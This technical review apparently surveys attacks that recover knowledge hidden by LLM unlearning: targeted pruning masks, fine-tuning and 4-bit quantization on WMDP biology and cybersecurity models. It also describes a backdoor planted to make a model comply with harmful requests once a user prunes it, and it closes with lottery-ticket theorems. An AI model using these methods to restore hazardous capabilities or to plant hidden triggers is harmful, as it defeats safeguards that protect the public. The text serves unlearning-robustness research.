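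On the cybersecurity questions, the results differed more between unlearning methods. The original model scored 42.6%. Pruning raised RMU's score from 27.7% to 41.8%, recovering 95% of the loss. It moved NPO only from 32.7% to 33.1% and DPO from 33.5% to 33.6%, which are negligible changes on 1,987 questions. Fine-tuning on five examples brought both of those models to 40.0%, so testing them only with these masks would have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone. Łucki and colleagues warn that the cybersecurity figures are more volatile because the gaps between the original and unlearned models' scores are small, about ten points for NPO and DPO.

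Results can also depend on the prompt format. Zephyr's format puts special markers around each turn of a conversation. Łucki and colleagues noticed that an edit or an attack sometimes worked with the markers and failed without them, so they ran the tests both ways. With the markers, the biology shares for pruning are 65% for RMU, 25% for NPO and 54% for DPO, each somewhat lower than without them but in the same order.

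### Which weights the masks removed

Łucki and colleagues describe the deleted weights inconsistently. They say their method removes neurons that contribute only to storing hazardous knowledge, but in their results they say the same weights caused the model to lose that knowledge. Deleting weights that store knowledge should lower the score, but the score rose, so the masks must have removed mostly weights that were blocking that knowledge. The researchers do not give a formula for the score, say which model output they computed it on, or say whether each reported mask was the best of several.

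The mix-up may occur because an unsigned score ranks weights by how strongly they affect the model's behavior on hazardous text, not by the direction of the effect. In an edited model, the suppressor may have the largest effect, as C does in the example. Someone looking for the stored knowledge could therefore find the suppressor instead, without noticing any difference in the procedure.

Later users of the technique explicitly targeted the unlearning edit itself. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, scored each neuron's influence on the unlearning, using the forget set, and on general ability, using ordinary Wikipedia text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise scores weights against the forgetting and retaining objectives. Neither paper can establish what Łucki and colleagues did, but the reading that they also targeted the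 edit is the one that agrees with the direction of the results.

Łucki and colleagues found independent evidence that RMU adds something compact enough to delete. They gave the RMU model a question containing the word "virulence" and compared the activations for each word fragment at the last edited layer. Before that word, the activations differed from one another as usual. From the fragment "vir" onwards, they all pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical directions). This did not happen in the original model. RMU had apparently installed a switch that a suspicious word turns on and that stays on for the rest of the text. A mask can break this switch by deleting either what detects the word or what injects the noise.

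Removing directions one layer at a time supports the same conclusion. For RMU, removing them at that single layer was enough to bring the biology score to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, no single layer brought it above about 38%, so those edits seem to work through many layers. This fits the poor result of pruning on NPO. It fits the DPO model less well because pruning recovered 62% there, so whether a mask works must depend on more than how widely an edit spreads over the layers.

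### Nine more models, and masks that cross subjects

Dang and colleagues pruned nine versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity. Three used RMU or one of two close relatives. Adaptive RMU scales the random target to the size of the original activations, and random steering vectors (RSV) add a random vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. The other six used NPO, its simplified form SimNPO, or DPO, each with one of two retain losses. One loss penalises divergence between the edited and original models' output probabilities (KL), and the other penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of those probabilities (MSE).

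Pruning with scores computed on the biology forget set raised the RMU, Adaptive RMU, RSV, NPO and DPO models from 27–29% to between 53.9% and 57.8% on biology. The unedited model scored 64.5%, so pruning recovered 70% to 82% of the lost performance.

They also computed scores on the cybersecurity forget set and then tested the pruned models on both subjects. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning with the resulting masks. The unedited model scored 44.3% on cybersecurity.

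| Edit | Cybersecurity | Recovered share | Biology | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.6 → 40.6 | 76% | 28.0 → 53.9 | 71% |
| Adaptive RMU | 27.9 → 41.3 | 82% | 29.4 → 53.1 | 68% |
| RSV | 28.9 → 39.4 | 68% | 27.8 → 37.2 | 26% |
| NPO + KL | 25.6 → 40.6 | 80% | 28.8 → 49.8 | 59% |
| NPO + MSE | 25.4 → 36.3 | 58% | 27.0 → 52.7 | 69% |
| DPO + KL | 25.1 → 35.3 | 53% | 29.1 → 53.7 | 69% |
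| DPO + MSE | 23.9 → 37.4 | 66% | 28.0 → 44.9 | 46% |
| SimNPO + KL | 27.1 → 39.9 | 74% | 26.5 → 45.3 | 49% |
| SimNPO + MSE | 26.7 → 37.0 | 59% | 27.6 → 54.2 | 72% |

The biology columns are the best evidence in these experiments that pruning uncovers knowledge. The forget set for cybersecurity consists of passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, so scores computed on it contain almost no information about what particular viruses do. Yet the masks raised biology accuracy by 9 to 27 points, and by at least 16 in eight of the nine models. Each edit had probably installed a suppressor that acted on both subjects, so deleting it for one also released the other. In the same study, fine-tuning on cybersecurity passages alone also brought back biology knowledge.

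Dang and colleagues give further reason to think that these edits leave knowledge in the model and suppress it when a trigger appears. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one of the wrong options with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. The unedited model's accuracy rose slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, and the NPO model with the KL retain loss fell from 55.8% to 29.4%, close to guessing. If the edits had only removed knowledge of viruses, it would be hard to explain why one word hurt performance on unrelated subjects. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden reaction that an attacker plants in a model and triggers with a chosen phrase.

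Their own remedy adds noise to the activations on harmless text during unlearning, so that the model reacts less to stray trigger words. The noise made little difference to the results of pruning. On cybersecurity, the pruned models' scores with and without the noise never differed by more than three points. Reducing sensitivity to the trigger on harmless questions evidently does not make the unlearned knowledge harder to recover.

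The way masks were selected for these figures favours the attacker. For each model, Dang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of cutoffs and reported the mask with the highest accuracy on the WMDP questions, which also supply the final score. *Beyond Forgetting*, which tested pruning on eight variants of representation misdirection, also reports the best result from a grid. Picking the best of many noisy results overstates accuracy. On 1,273 questions, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so if all 25 masks were equally good, the best would look about 2.7 points better than it was, or less if the masks resembled one another. The gains on biology with biology masks were 25 to 30 points, so selection cannot account for them. Selection also could not have supplied the answers, since picking one mask out of 25 conveys fewer than five bits of information. A real attacker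 could select masks the same way, because the WMDP questions are public.

The results for NPO are harder to reconcile with those of Łucki and colleagues. Pruning recovered 31% of the biology score from their NPO model and 77% from each of the two that Dang and colleagues made. Selection among cutoffs explains little of this gap unless Łucki and colleagues happened to choose a poor mask, which is possible because the result depends heavily on the cutoff. The models were also trained differently. Dang and colleagues updated only three layers in every model, to save memory, and stopped after 500 steps of four passages each. Łucki and colleagues mention no such restriction and made three passes through a dataset built from about 10,000 biology questions. A short edit confined to three layers concentrates the suppression of knowledge in one place, where a mask can remove it.

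The learning rate probably does not explain the difference. In the letter-counting networks, a higher rate made the old skill harder to revive, but Dang and colleagues used a rate five times higher than Łucki and colleagues did, and their models were easier to revive. If the difference comes from the models, the extent of the edit is a more plausible reason. How well NPO resists pruning therefore depends not only on the loss but also on which weights the developer lets it change and for how long. Depending on those choices, a mask can largely undo the edit or barely affect it.

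### Pruning beside stronger attacks

Dang and colleagues also ran the other attacks, and their ranking partly differs from that of Łucki and colleagues. On cybersecurity, removing directions with the help of the original model beat pruning on seven of the nine models, while pruning did slightly better on the other two, RMU and Adaptive RMU. Pruning beat the optimised prefix on all nine, usually by about ten points, whereas Łucki and colleagues had found the prefix equal to pruning on RMU and better on NPO. Prefixes come from a long search that may not find a good string, so their scores probably vary more with effort and luck.

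Relearning does not always recover much more accuracy than pruning, and against RMU their gains have been similar. In *TRIAGE*, a relearning attack on Zephyr raised accuracy from near chance by 27.8 points for RMU and 26.9 for RSV. Pruning raised it by 24.1 points on the RMU model of Łucki and colleagues and by 29.7 on that of Dang and colleagues. The models and test procedures differ, so we cannot tell from these figures which attack is stronger.

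Fine-tuning has a clearer lead in a broader comparison. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights) during each run and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They ran eleven attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt, two altered the activations, three were kinds of fine-tuning, and one was pruning.

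No unlearning method withstood every attack. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions, and the best checkpoint of each method scored between 24% and 32%. For each model, the strongest attack on weights or activations raised the score to between 57% and 71% in seven of the eight cases. The eighth model, trained specifically to resist tampering, reached only 36%, but it had also lost much of its ability to write fluently. Pruning was one of these attacks, so it raised that model's score by at most eight points. None of the five prompt attacks raised any model above 39%.

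Che and colleagues found fine-tuning attacks especially effective. For every unlearning method that preserved the model's usefulness, fine-tuning raised the score by more than 30 points, and a single training step raised it by more than 25 for six of the eight. Pruning, by contrast, tended to work well on the same models as prompt attacks across the 65 checkpoints. Its pattern of success most resembled those of fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text and of prompt attacks that use no gradients. These attacks all disturb the model without targeting the weights that the edit changed, so they probably succeed where the suppression is so fragile that almost any disturbance breaks it.

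The pruning in this study might be expected to miss a suppressor. Che and colleagues used Wanda, a standard method for making models smaller, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the input it receives, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. They removed 15% of the weights, many times more than Łucki and colleagues did, but chose them for being unimportant. According to the paper, the attacks other than fine-tuning used 64 held-out biology questions from WMDP. If Che and colleagues measured the inputs on those questions, Wanda would have tended to keep whatever was most active on hazardous biology. A suppressor that reacts strongly to such text would then score high and be among the last parts removed.

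In the four-weight example, this is the difference between deleting C and deleting B. The weights' contributions to the hazardous question, from largest to smallest in size, are C, A, D, B, so a method that removes the smallest first deletes B. The hazardous total then falls from −3.0 to −3.5 and the ordinary total from 4.8 to 2.8, so the model gets worse at both. Wanda can still recover knowledge if the suppressor depends on many small weights working together. But when Wanda fails, its failure is little evidence of what a mask aimed at the edit would have done to the same model.

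## Pruning and quantization done only to shrink a model

People who compress a model only to make it smaller have no examples of the hidden knowledge to guide them, unlike someone who builds a targeted mask. Compression could still undo the edit that hid the knowledge if that edit is in the part of the weights that compression discards.

### Why pruning might remove an edit

Magnitude pruning, which zeroes a chosen percentage of the smallest weights in each layer, needs no data. Wanda also uses the inputs each weight receives. SparseGPT, another common method, uses the inputs too, but then adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the lost ones, so its result is not a mask. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports that users commonly aim to delete 50% of the weights. Magnitude pruning is too crude for that, and one ordinary seven-billion-weight model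 pruned this way to 50% scored zero on several benchmarks.

A mask can bring a small edited weight close to its original value, though it cannot restore that value exactly. Suppose an edit lowers two weights by 0.01, one from 0.004 to −0.006 and the other from 0.300 to 0.290. Deleting the first weight sets it to 0, which is closer to 0.004 than −0.006 is. Deleting the second would move it much further from its original value than the edit did. Magnitude pruning deletes the first and keeps the second, so it tends to undo the edit in small weights while leaving it in place in large ones.

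How much capability pruning recovers depends on which weights hold the edit's changes. In the earlier toy model, the path that carries the fact contributes 4.0 and the suppressor −6.0, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.12. If the suppressor is spread evenly over the weights, deleting a fifth of them weakens it to about −4.8 and raises the probability only to 0.31. Deleting half would raise it to 0.73, but only if the path that carries the fact stayed intact, which it probably would not. Recovery should therefore rise with the amount of pruning, then fall as the model itself breaks down. If the edit's changes are concentrated in small weights, recovery should peak earlier and higher.

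### A rounding example

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 in place of 16, by rounding it to the nearest of a limited set of values. With N bits, a common rule is

Q(w) = s · round(w/s), where s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1).

In a group of weights whose largest member is 0.8, the step s is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose an edit has moved one weight from 0.320 to 0.310. At 4 bits both values round to 0.3, so quantization removes the edit to this weight. At 8 bits the original rounds to 0.31875 and the edited weight to 0.3125, so the two values still differ.

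Rounding is related to masking but is not a form of it. In this group, it zeroes only the weights between −0.05 and 0.05 and gives most of the others a new value, which a mask-only adversary may not do. It is still relevant because simple rounding uses no text about the removed subject, so it cannot teach the model anything, and any capability that returns must already have been in the weights.

### What 4-bit rounding brings back

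Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on two models of seven billion weights each. One had learned the Harry Potter novels and the other a set of BBC news articles, both texts from the MUSE unlearning benchmark. They made the models forget these texts by gradient ascent or NPO, either alone or with a retain loss (ordinary training on the retain set or the KL penalty), and then rounded the weights.

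The table gives results for the novels. The first two columns measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and the next two measure how well the model answers questions about the retain set.

| Model | Passages, full precision | Passages, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
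| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

The recovered share for passages is between 66% and 72% for three of the edits and 18% for the fourth. A model that had never seen the novels could not have produced the three high scores. On retained knowledge, the edited models scored between 33.7 and 58.6 before rounding, and afterwards all four came within three points of the rounded original. Rounding seems to have reversed most of the edits' effects, including the harm to retained knowledge.

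Quantizing to 8 bits changed the passage scores of these four kinds of edit by at most 1.2 points on both sets of texts. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods, use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding, but their passage scores on the news articles were within four points of those from plain rounding. Gradient ascent without a retain loss resisted recovery, but only because it had reduced the model's score to zero on everything, including the retain set.

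Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a retain loss kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures for the news articles, with a rise from 13% to 54%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. On the news articles, the four edits with a retain loss average 31.5 on passages after rounding, which is 54% of the original model's score before rounding (58.4) but 92% of its score after rounding (34.2). The 54% figure is more useful for judging how much an attacker gains, and the 92% figure for judging how much of the edit is left.

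The effect is weaker on some other tests. An appendix to *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* covers models made to forget famous people. On question answering, where the original model scored 76.4, 4-bit rounding raised the gradient-ascent model from 27.6 to 49.3, recovering 44% of the lost score. NPO rose from 36.1 to 42.7, recovering 16%. Another appendix reports that rounding raised the RMU model's score on passages from the novels from 14.2 to 50.5. But this model was already badly damaged at full precision, scoring zero on retained knowledge, and rounding raised that score to 41.8 as well. The RMU result shows that rounding can undo a badly tuned edit, which is less worrying than undoing a good one.

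### Why rounding undoes these edits

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the small size of the changes. Unlearning methods protect the rest of the model with low learning rates and retain losses, so most weights barely move, and the rounded edited model is nearly identical to the rounded original. *QUAIL* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that at 4 bits more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value with and without the edit.

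Despite that count, a small edit can survive rounding if it pushes a weight across a boundary. In the example above, a weight at 0.352 rounds to 0.4, but an edit that lowers it by 0.01 makes it round to 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change one-thousandth the size of the step pushes about one weight in a thousand across a boundary. Each weight that crosses moves by a whole step, a thousand times as far as the edit moved it, so the average change over many weights is as large as before. Rounding concentrates the change in a few weights and makes it much noisier, but does not erase it.

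The original models raise the same doubt. They had learned the novels through five epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and the unlearning runs on the novels used the same number of epochs and learning rate. After rounding, the original model still scored 85.3 on passages, compared with 13.6 for a model never trained on the novels. If rounding wiped out all changes of that size, it should have wiped out the novels too. The original training covered more text, so its changes may have been larger. Still, the unlearning edits seem to have been more fragile than the knowledge they suppressed, and size alone may not explain why.

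Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this better. They describe the unlearned model as sitting in a narrow basin, where the forgetting holds only for weights very close to the ones that training found. To see what rounding does there, they approximate the change in the loss as

gᵀε + ½ · εᵀHε,

where ε is the list of changes that rounding makes to the weights, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. A large g or H means that a small disturbance has a large effect. In their plots for the news articles, the loss on the forget set curves much more sharply around the unlearned model than the loss on the retain set does.

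Both accounts have some experimental support. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and confined the updates to the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For gradient ascent with KL, this lowered the 4-bit passage score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, so larger changes do survive rounding. Retained knowledge, however, fell from 51.3 to 35.5. Wang and colleagues instead simulated rounding during unlearning for the weights that most affect the forget loss relative to the retain loss. This alone lowered the same passage score to 6.2, but retained knowledge also fell, to 32.2.

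The difference matters for masks because, if the forgetting depends on the weights staying in a narrow basin, almost any disturbance might undo it, including a mask that wasn't designed to target the edit. If rounding simply erases small changes, we can learn little about deletion from the result.

Research from 2026 suggests that the weakness is common but avoidable. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding generally leaves more memorised text than 8-bit. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) made edits less sensitive to 4-bit rounding by training a small set of added weights and freezing the original ones. *KUDA* (2026) used a method that changes a model's internal representations. Some scores fluctuated at 4 bits, but knowledge did not consistently return, and on WMDP the hazardous knowledge remained suppressed.

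### What ordinary pruning brings back

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) provide the closest test of routine pruning in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They studied whether edits and compression can be combined, and in one case they unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from Llama-3-8B and then pruned the model. The table shows accuracy on 3,260 WMDP questions after pruning with Wanda, along with general accuracy on MMLU for the model edited by gradient difference.

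| Weights deleted | Unedited, WMDP | Gradient difference, WMDP | RMU, WMDP | Gradient difference, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 26% | 29% | 52% |
| 25% | 56% | 35% | 29% | 58% |
| 35% | 54% | 38% | 28% | 56% |
| 45% | 50% | 46% | 29% | 51% |
| 55% | 36% | 37% | 27% | 39% |
| 65% | 26% | 26% | 25% | 23% |

For gradient difference, deleting 45% of the weights gives a recovered share of 63%. The paper does not single out this rise, and its overall advice is to unlearn before compressing. The toy model predicts that accuracy will climb, peak and then collapse if the edit fails before the knowledge does. At 45%, the edited model is only four points behind the unedited model pruned by the same amount, and by 55% the two are level. Heavy rounding also left little difference between the edited and unedited models on the novels.

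The size of the effect is uncertain. Rounding to 8 bits left the unedited model's MMLU score unchanged, but the gradient-difference model's score fell from 52% to 35%. Either this edit was extremely unstable, or the compressed models came from different unlearning runs than the uncompressed one. If they came from different runs, the rise from 26% to 46% combines the effect of pruning with differences between runs.

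Deleting nearly half the weights of the RMU model recovered none of its lost capability. Łucki and colleagues, working with a different RMU model, had recovered 70% of the lost biology score by deleting under 1% of the weights, chosen for their role in the edit. The contrast is large enough to suggest that a suppressor can be easy to delete on purpose but is unlikely to be deleted by accident.

Pruning with SparseGPT left the model edited with gradient difference at 27% or 28% with up to 55% of its weights deleted, whereas Wanda had brought knowledge back. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to what it was before pruning, so in an edited model it also preserves the output that hides the knowledge. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did not restore the knowledge either, as gradient difference stayed at 24% and RMU at 27% to 29%. The recovery that Zhang and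 colleagues found therefore does not occur with every model and edit.

A small 2026 experiment tested magnitude pruning on a Llama-3.2 model of about one billion weights that had been trained to forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. One person ran it in two weeks, without repeat runs, so its figures are rough. The score was the average probability the model gave to the correct answer, which was 0.88 for the original model and 0.12 for a never-trained baseline. NPO lowered the score to 0.21, and deleting the smallest 20% of the weights raised it to about 0.49, recovering 42% of the loss. Rounding the weights to 4 bits recovered about a fifth. Deleting 50% or more of the weights made the model useless.

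Two other methods in that experiment, SimNPO and a form of DPO that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, recovered 3% or less wherever the model still worked. Both had pushed the score below the never-trained baseline, while NPO had left it above, so NPO's edit may have been weaker. Even at NPO's peak, neither the pruned nor the rounded model produced the forgotten names, book titles or awards in its written answers to a sample of 20 questions. A correct answer can become much more probable and still be less probable than a wrong one, so whether this counts as recovery depends on the score used.

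These results conflict. After 4-bit rounding, models edited with NPO recovered two-thirds or more on the Harry Potter passages but about a fifth on TOFU. Capabilities removed by gradient difference came back after Wanda pruning but not after rounding. Model size probably plays a part. A model with one billion weights has less spare capacity than one with eight billion, so pruning may break it before undoing the edit. The strength of the edit also matters, as the tenfold increase in learning rate showed. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for gradient difference, five times the rate in the rounding experiments on the novels, which may be why their edit survived rounding. The tests also differ in whether the model must continue a memorised passage, favour a known answer, or pick one of four options. Separating these causes would require testing one model and one edit at several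 strengths with the same score.

### Behaviour planted to appear after pruning

Egashira and colleagues asked whether someone could publish a model that behaves well as released but badly once a user prunes it. The publisher does not know which pruning method the user will choose, but the common methods mostly give the lowest scores to the same weights, so the publisher can use one set of Wanda scores to estimate well enough which weights any of them will remove.

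The publisher first fine-tunes the model to misbehave, changing only the half of the weights with the highest scores, which pruning is likely to keep. The publisher then trains the misbehaviour away, changing only the 1% or 5% of weights with the lowest scores. This repair is a suppressor in the sense used here, and it works while all the weights are in place. When the user prunes the model with a routine mask, the mask deletes the repair and the misbehaviour returns.

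In one test, the planted behaviour was to answer harmful requests. Before pruning, the tampered version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.0% of them, compared with 7.3% for the untouched model, so it would have looked safer in a safety check. It complied with 92.3% after either magnitude pruning of 20% of the weights or Wanda pruning of 50%, while untouched models pruned in the same ways complied with 9.0% and 16.3% respectively. After SparseGPT pruning of 50%, the tampered model complied with 36.0%. The attack also worked on four other models, and it could make a model refuse harmless questions or insert a brand name into its answers.

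When Egashira and colleagues put exactly the repair weights back into the Wanda-pruned Llama model, compliance fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, confirming that pruning those weights had caused the compliance. A user could not easily do the same, because identifying the weights requires scores from the model before it was tampered with. When the researchers instead restored the lowest-scoring 5% of weights, using scores from the tampered model, compliance fell only to 35.7%.

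This proves that a standard mask can release hidden behaviour, but not that unlearning leaves knowledge where such a mask can release it. The publisher here chose where to put the suppressor, which an unlearning method does not do. Location made a large difference even within the attack. When the repair covered the lowest 10% of the weights rather than 1% or 5%, pruning released noticeably less of the harmful behaviour. An ordinary unlearning run can change weights far outside that 10%.

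## Theorems on accurate subnetworks in random networks

In the experiments so far, masks brought back capabilities that earlier training had put into the weights. The purest case of building a capability is masking a random, untrained network, where the capability can come only from the choice of which weights to keep. Mathematicians have proved that a good choice exists for a very wide range of tasks if the network is large enough, and their proofs give a sufficient size.

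### Two lottery ticket hypotheses

The original hypothesis, from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Finding such subnetworks in advance would reduce the compute needed for training, but *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes limited progress on this. The hypothesis has little bearing on a mask-only adversary, who is not allowed to train the remaining weights.

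The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. Experiments suggested this before anyone proved it. Zhou and colleagues found supermasks for handwritten digits, and *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) cites a random image-recognition network, a Wide ResNet-50, that matched a fully trained ResNet-34 after pruning alone. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and works on finding them efficiently.

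Each theorem takes any target network f, such as one trained to do the task, and a larger network g with random weights. It gives a size for g at which, with high probability, some mask brings g's output within ε of f(x) for every input x of length at most 1. This bounds the worst error over all these inputs, which is stricter than bounding the average error on a test set. The theorems limit the input length because multiplying the input to these networks by ten multiplies the output, and any error in it, by ten.

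The theorems apply whatever function the target network computes. If a small network could answer questions about pathogens, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that answers them almost identically.

### The first proof

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They drew every weight of g independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. For a target with l layers, g has 2l layers and a width polynomial in the target's dimensions and in 1/ε. Each layer of the target must have a spectral norm of at most 1, which means it can't lengthen the vector it receives, and no weight may exceed 1/√k in magnitude, where k is the number of inputs to its layer.

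The proof starts with one target weight w, which turns an input x into wx. The neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Since a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) for any number a, two neurons can compute wx. One has an incoming weight of w and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has −w and −1. Only the first is active when wx is positive, and only the second when wx is negative.

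A random network is unlikely to contain exactly these neurons, but with enough candidates some will come close. A random neuron has a chance of roughly ε² of having both weights within ε of the desired values. Malach and colleagues show that (4/ε²) · log(2/δ) candidates are enough to find both neurons with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.01, this comes to about 212,000 neurons, of which the mask keeps two to imitate one weight with an error of at most 0.02.

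Approximating a whole network requires far more accurate weights, because errors in early layers carry through to later ones. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) gives a formula for how these errors accumulate. By this formula, approximating a target network with 10 layers of 100 neurons to within 0.01 requires weights accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The paper calculates that the first proof would then need up to 2 × 10¹⁵ random neurons per target weight. The first proof therefore established that accurate subnetworks exist, but only in random networks far too large to build.

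### Sums of random numbers

The first proof is wasteful because it relies on finding single neurons that match. A neuron adds up its inputs, so a mask can keep several random weights and use their sum.

Orseau and colleagues build each target weight from pieces of decreasing size, much as a binary number adds a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. They need random numbers of every size, including very small ones, so they draw weights from a hyperbolic distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/|w| between a lower and an upper limit. This distribution produces as many weights between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. Because random pieces are never exactly a half or a quarter, each piece is about two-thirds the size of the one before, so the pieces overlap enough to cover the gaps. In the example above, this reduces the requirement from 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons per target weight to 630. They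 could also drop the restriction on spectral norms, but would then need up to 2,450 neurons per weight.

Developers don't usually draw starting weights from a hyperbolic distribution. Orseau and colleagues conjectured that uniform weights would work too, and Pensia and colleagues proved this independently at about the same time. Their proof used a result on the random subset-sum problem, the problem of finding how close to a target you can get by adding up some of a given set of random numbers.

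Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.41, 0.15, −0.88 and 0.27. The best single number is 0.27, which is off by 0.10. The first three add up to

0.62 − 0.41 + 0.15 = 0.36,

which is off by only 0.01. A mask that keeps these three and deletes the other two has built the weight almost exactly, though none of the five numbers is close to it. The same five numbers also serve for other targets. They have 32 subsets, counting the empty one, and every number between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.07 of one of the 32 sums. With at most one number kept, some targets in that range would be off by 0.2.

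Each further random number doubles the number of subsets, so the gaps between sums tend to halve. This is why the count grows only as log(1/ε). The theorem that Pensia and colleagues use, which George Lueker proved in 1998, covers n independent numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If

n ≥ C · log(2/min(ε, δ)),

where C is a fixed constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of some subset sum. Making the approximation a thousand times more accurate adds a fixed number of samples, whereas the first proof would need a million times as many.

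Doubling the number of sums would not help if they clustered together and left large gaps. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, prove a version for whole numbers that shows why this is unlikely. Let p be the share of targets that the sums can already reach to within the permitted error. When a new number X arrives, a target z comes within reach if z − X was already in reach, because adding X to that subset gives z. On average, this raises p by at least about p(1 − p)/4. With each new number, p therefore grows by at least an eighth while it is below a half, and the share still out of reach shrinks by at least an eighth once p is above a half. At the start only the empty subset is available, so p is about ε, and growing from ε to a half at a steady percentage rate takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε).

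### Two random layers in place of one trained layer

A mask cannot form these sums within a single random layer, because only one weight connects each input to each neuron, and the mask can only keep or delete that weight. The proofs therefore place a hidden layer of random neurons between the inputs and the outputs, which creates many paths from each input to each output.

For a positive input x, a path through a hidden neuron with incoming weight 0.5 and outgoing weight −0.82 outputs −0.41x. The ReLU blocks negative inputs to this neuron, while neurons with negative incoming weights pass only negative inputs. The mask keeps a subset of each group of neurons so that the products of incoming and outgoing weights in each subset add up to the target weight. Products of two uniform numbers are not uniform, but Lueker's theorem also applies to any distribution that contains a uniform one as a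 component. For the same reason, Pensia and colleagues could extend their result to networks with normally distributed weights, with a different constant.

To imitate a whole layer with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, the mask first cuts each hidden neuron off from all inputs but one. Each input then has its own group of hidden neurons. All the outputs can share these groups, because every output has its own outgoing weights from them and can select its own subset. This sharing is what keeps the layer narrow. The resulting condition on the number n of hidden neurons, in the form that Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, give it, is

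n ≥ C · d₁ · log(2d₁d₂/ε).

If the condition holds, with probability at least 1 − ε some mask brings the two random layers within ε of the target layer. The random weights must be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the target layer must have a spectral norm of at most 1. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs and an ε of 0.01, n must be at least about 1,450 times C. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises this minimum by only 16%, to about 1,680 times C.

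Repeating the construction for every layer of the target gives the full theorem, in which g is twice as deep as the target and wider by a logarithmic factor. Errors add across layers instead of multiplying because no target layer increases the norm of its input. A single random network almost certainly contains a good mask for every target of the given size, so changing only the mask makes it approximate a different target.

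The theorems for ordinary layered networks differ most in how the random weights are drawn, though the draws are always independent. The target has width d and l layers, and the stated widths omit constants and smaller factors.

| Theorem | Width of the random network | Distribution of each random weight |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | d⁵l²/ε² | Uniform between −1 and 1 |
| Orseau and colleagues | d² · log(dl/ε) | Hyperbolic, density proportional to 1/\|w\| |
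| Pensia and colleagues | d · log(dl/ε) | Uniform between −1 and 1, or another distribution with a uniform component |
| Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale | d · log(1/s) | Uniform over a grid from −1 to 1 with step s |

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so the possible values form a grid. The last row is closer to this case. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, had shown that a random network can reproduce a target on such a grid exactly if the networks also round some of the numbers that pass between layers. Their guarantee was weak because the chance that no suitable subset exists shrank only slowly as the network grew. In the 2026 version, this chance falls exponentially. The same formula also gives the log(1/ε) of Pensia and colleagues when the grid becomes infinitely fine. Kumar and Natale also found that the random network needs only one more layer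 than the target, instead of twice as many layers, if its width grows by another logarithmic factor.

### Where the information comes from

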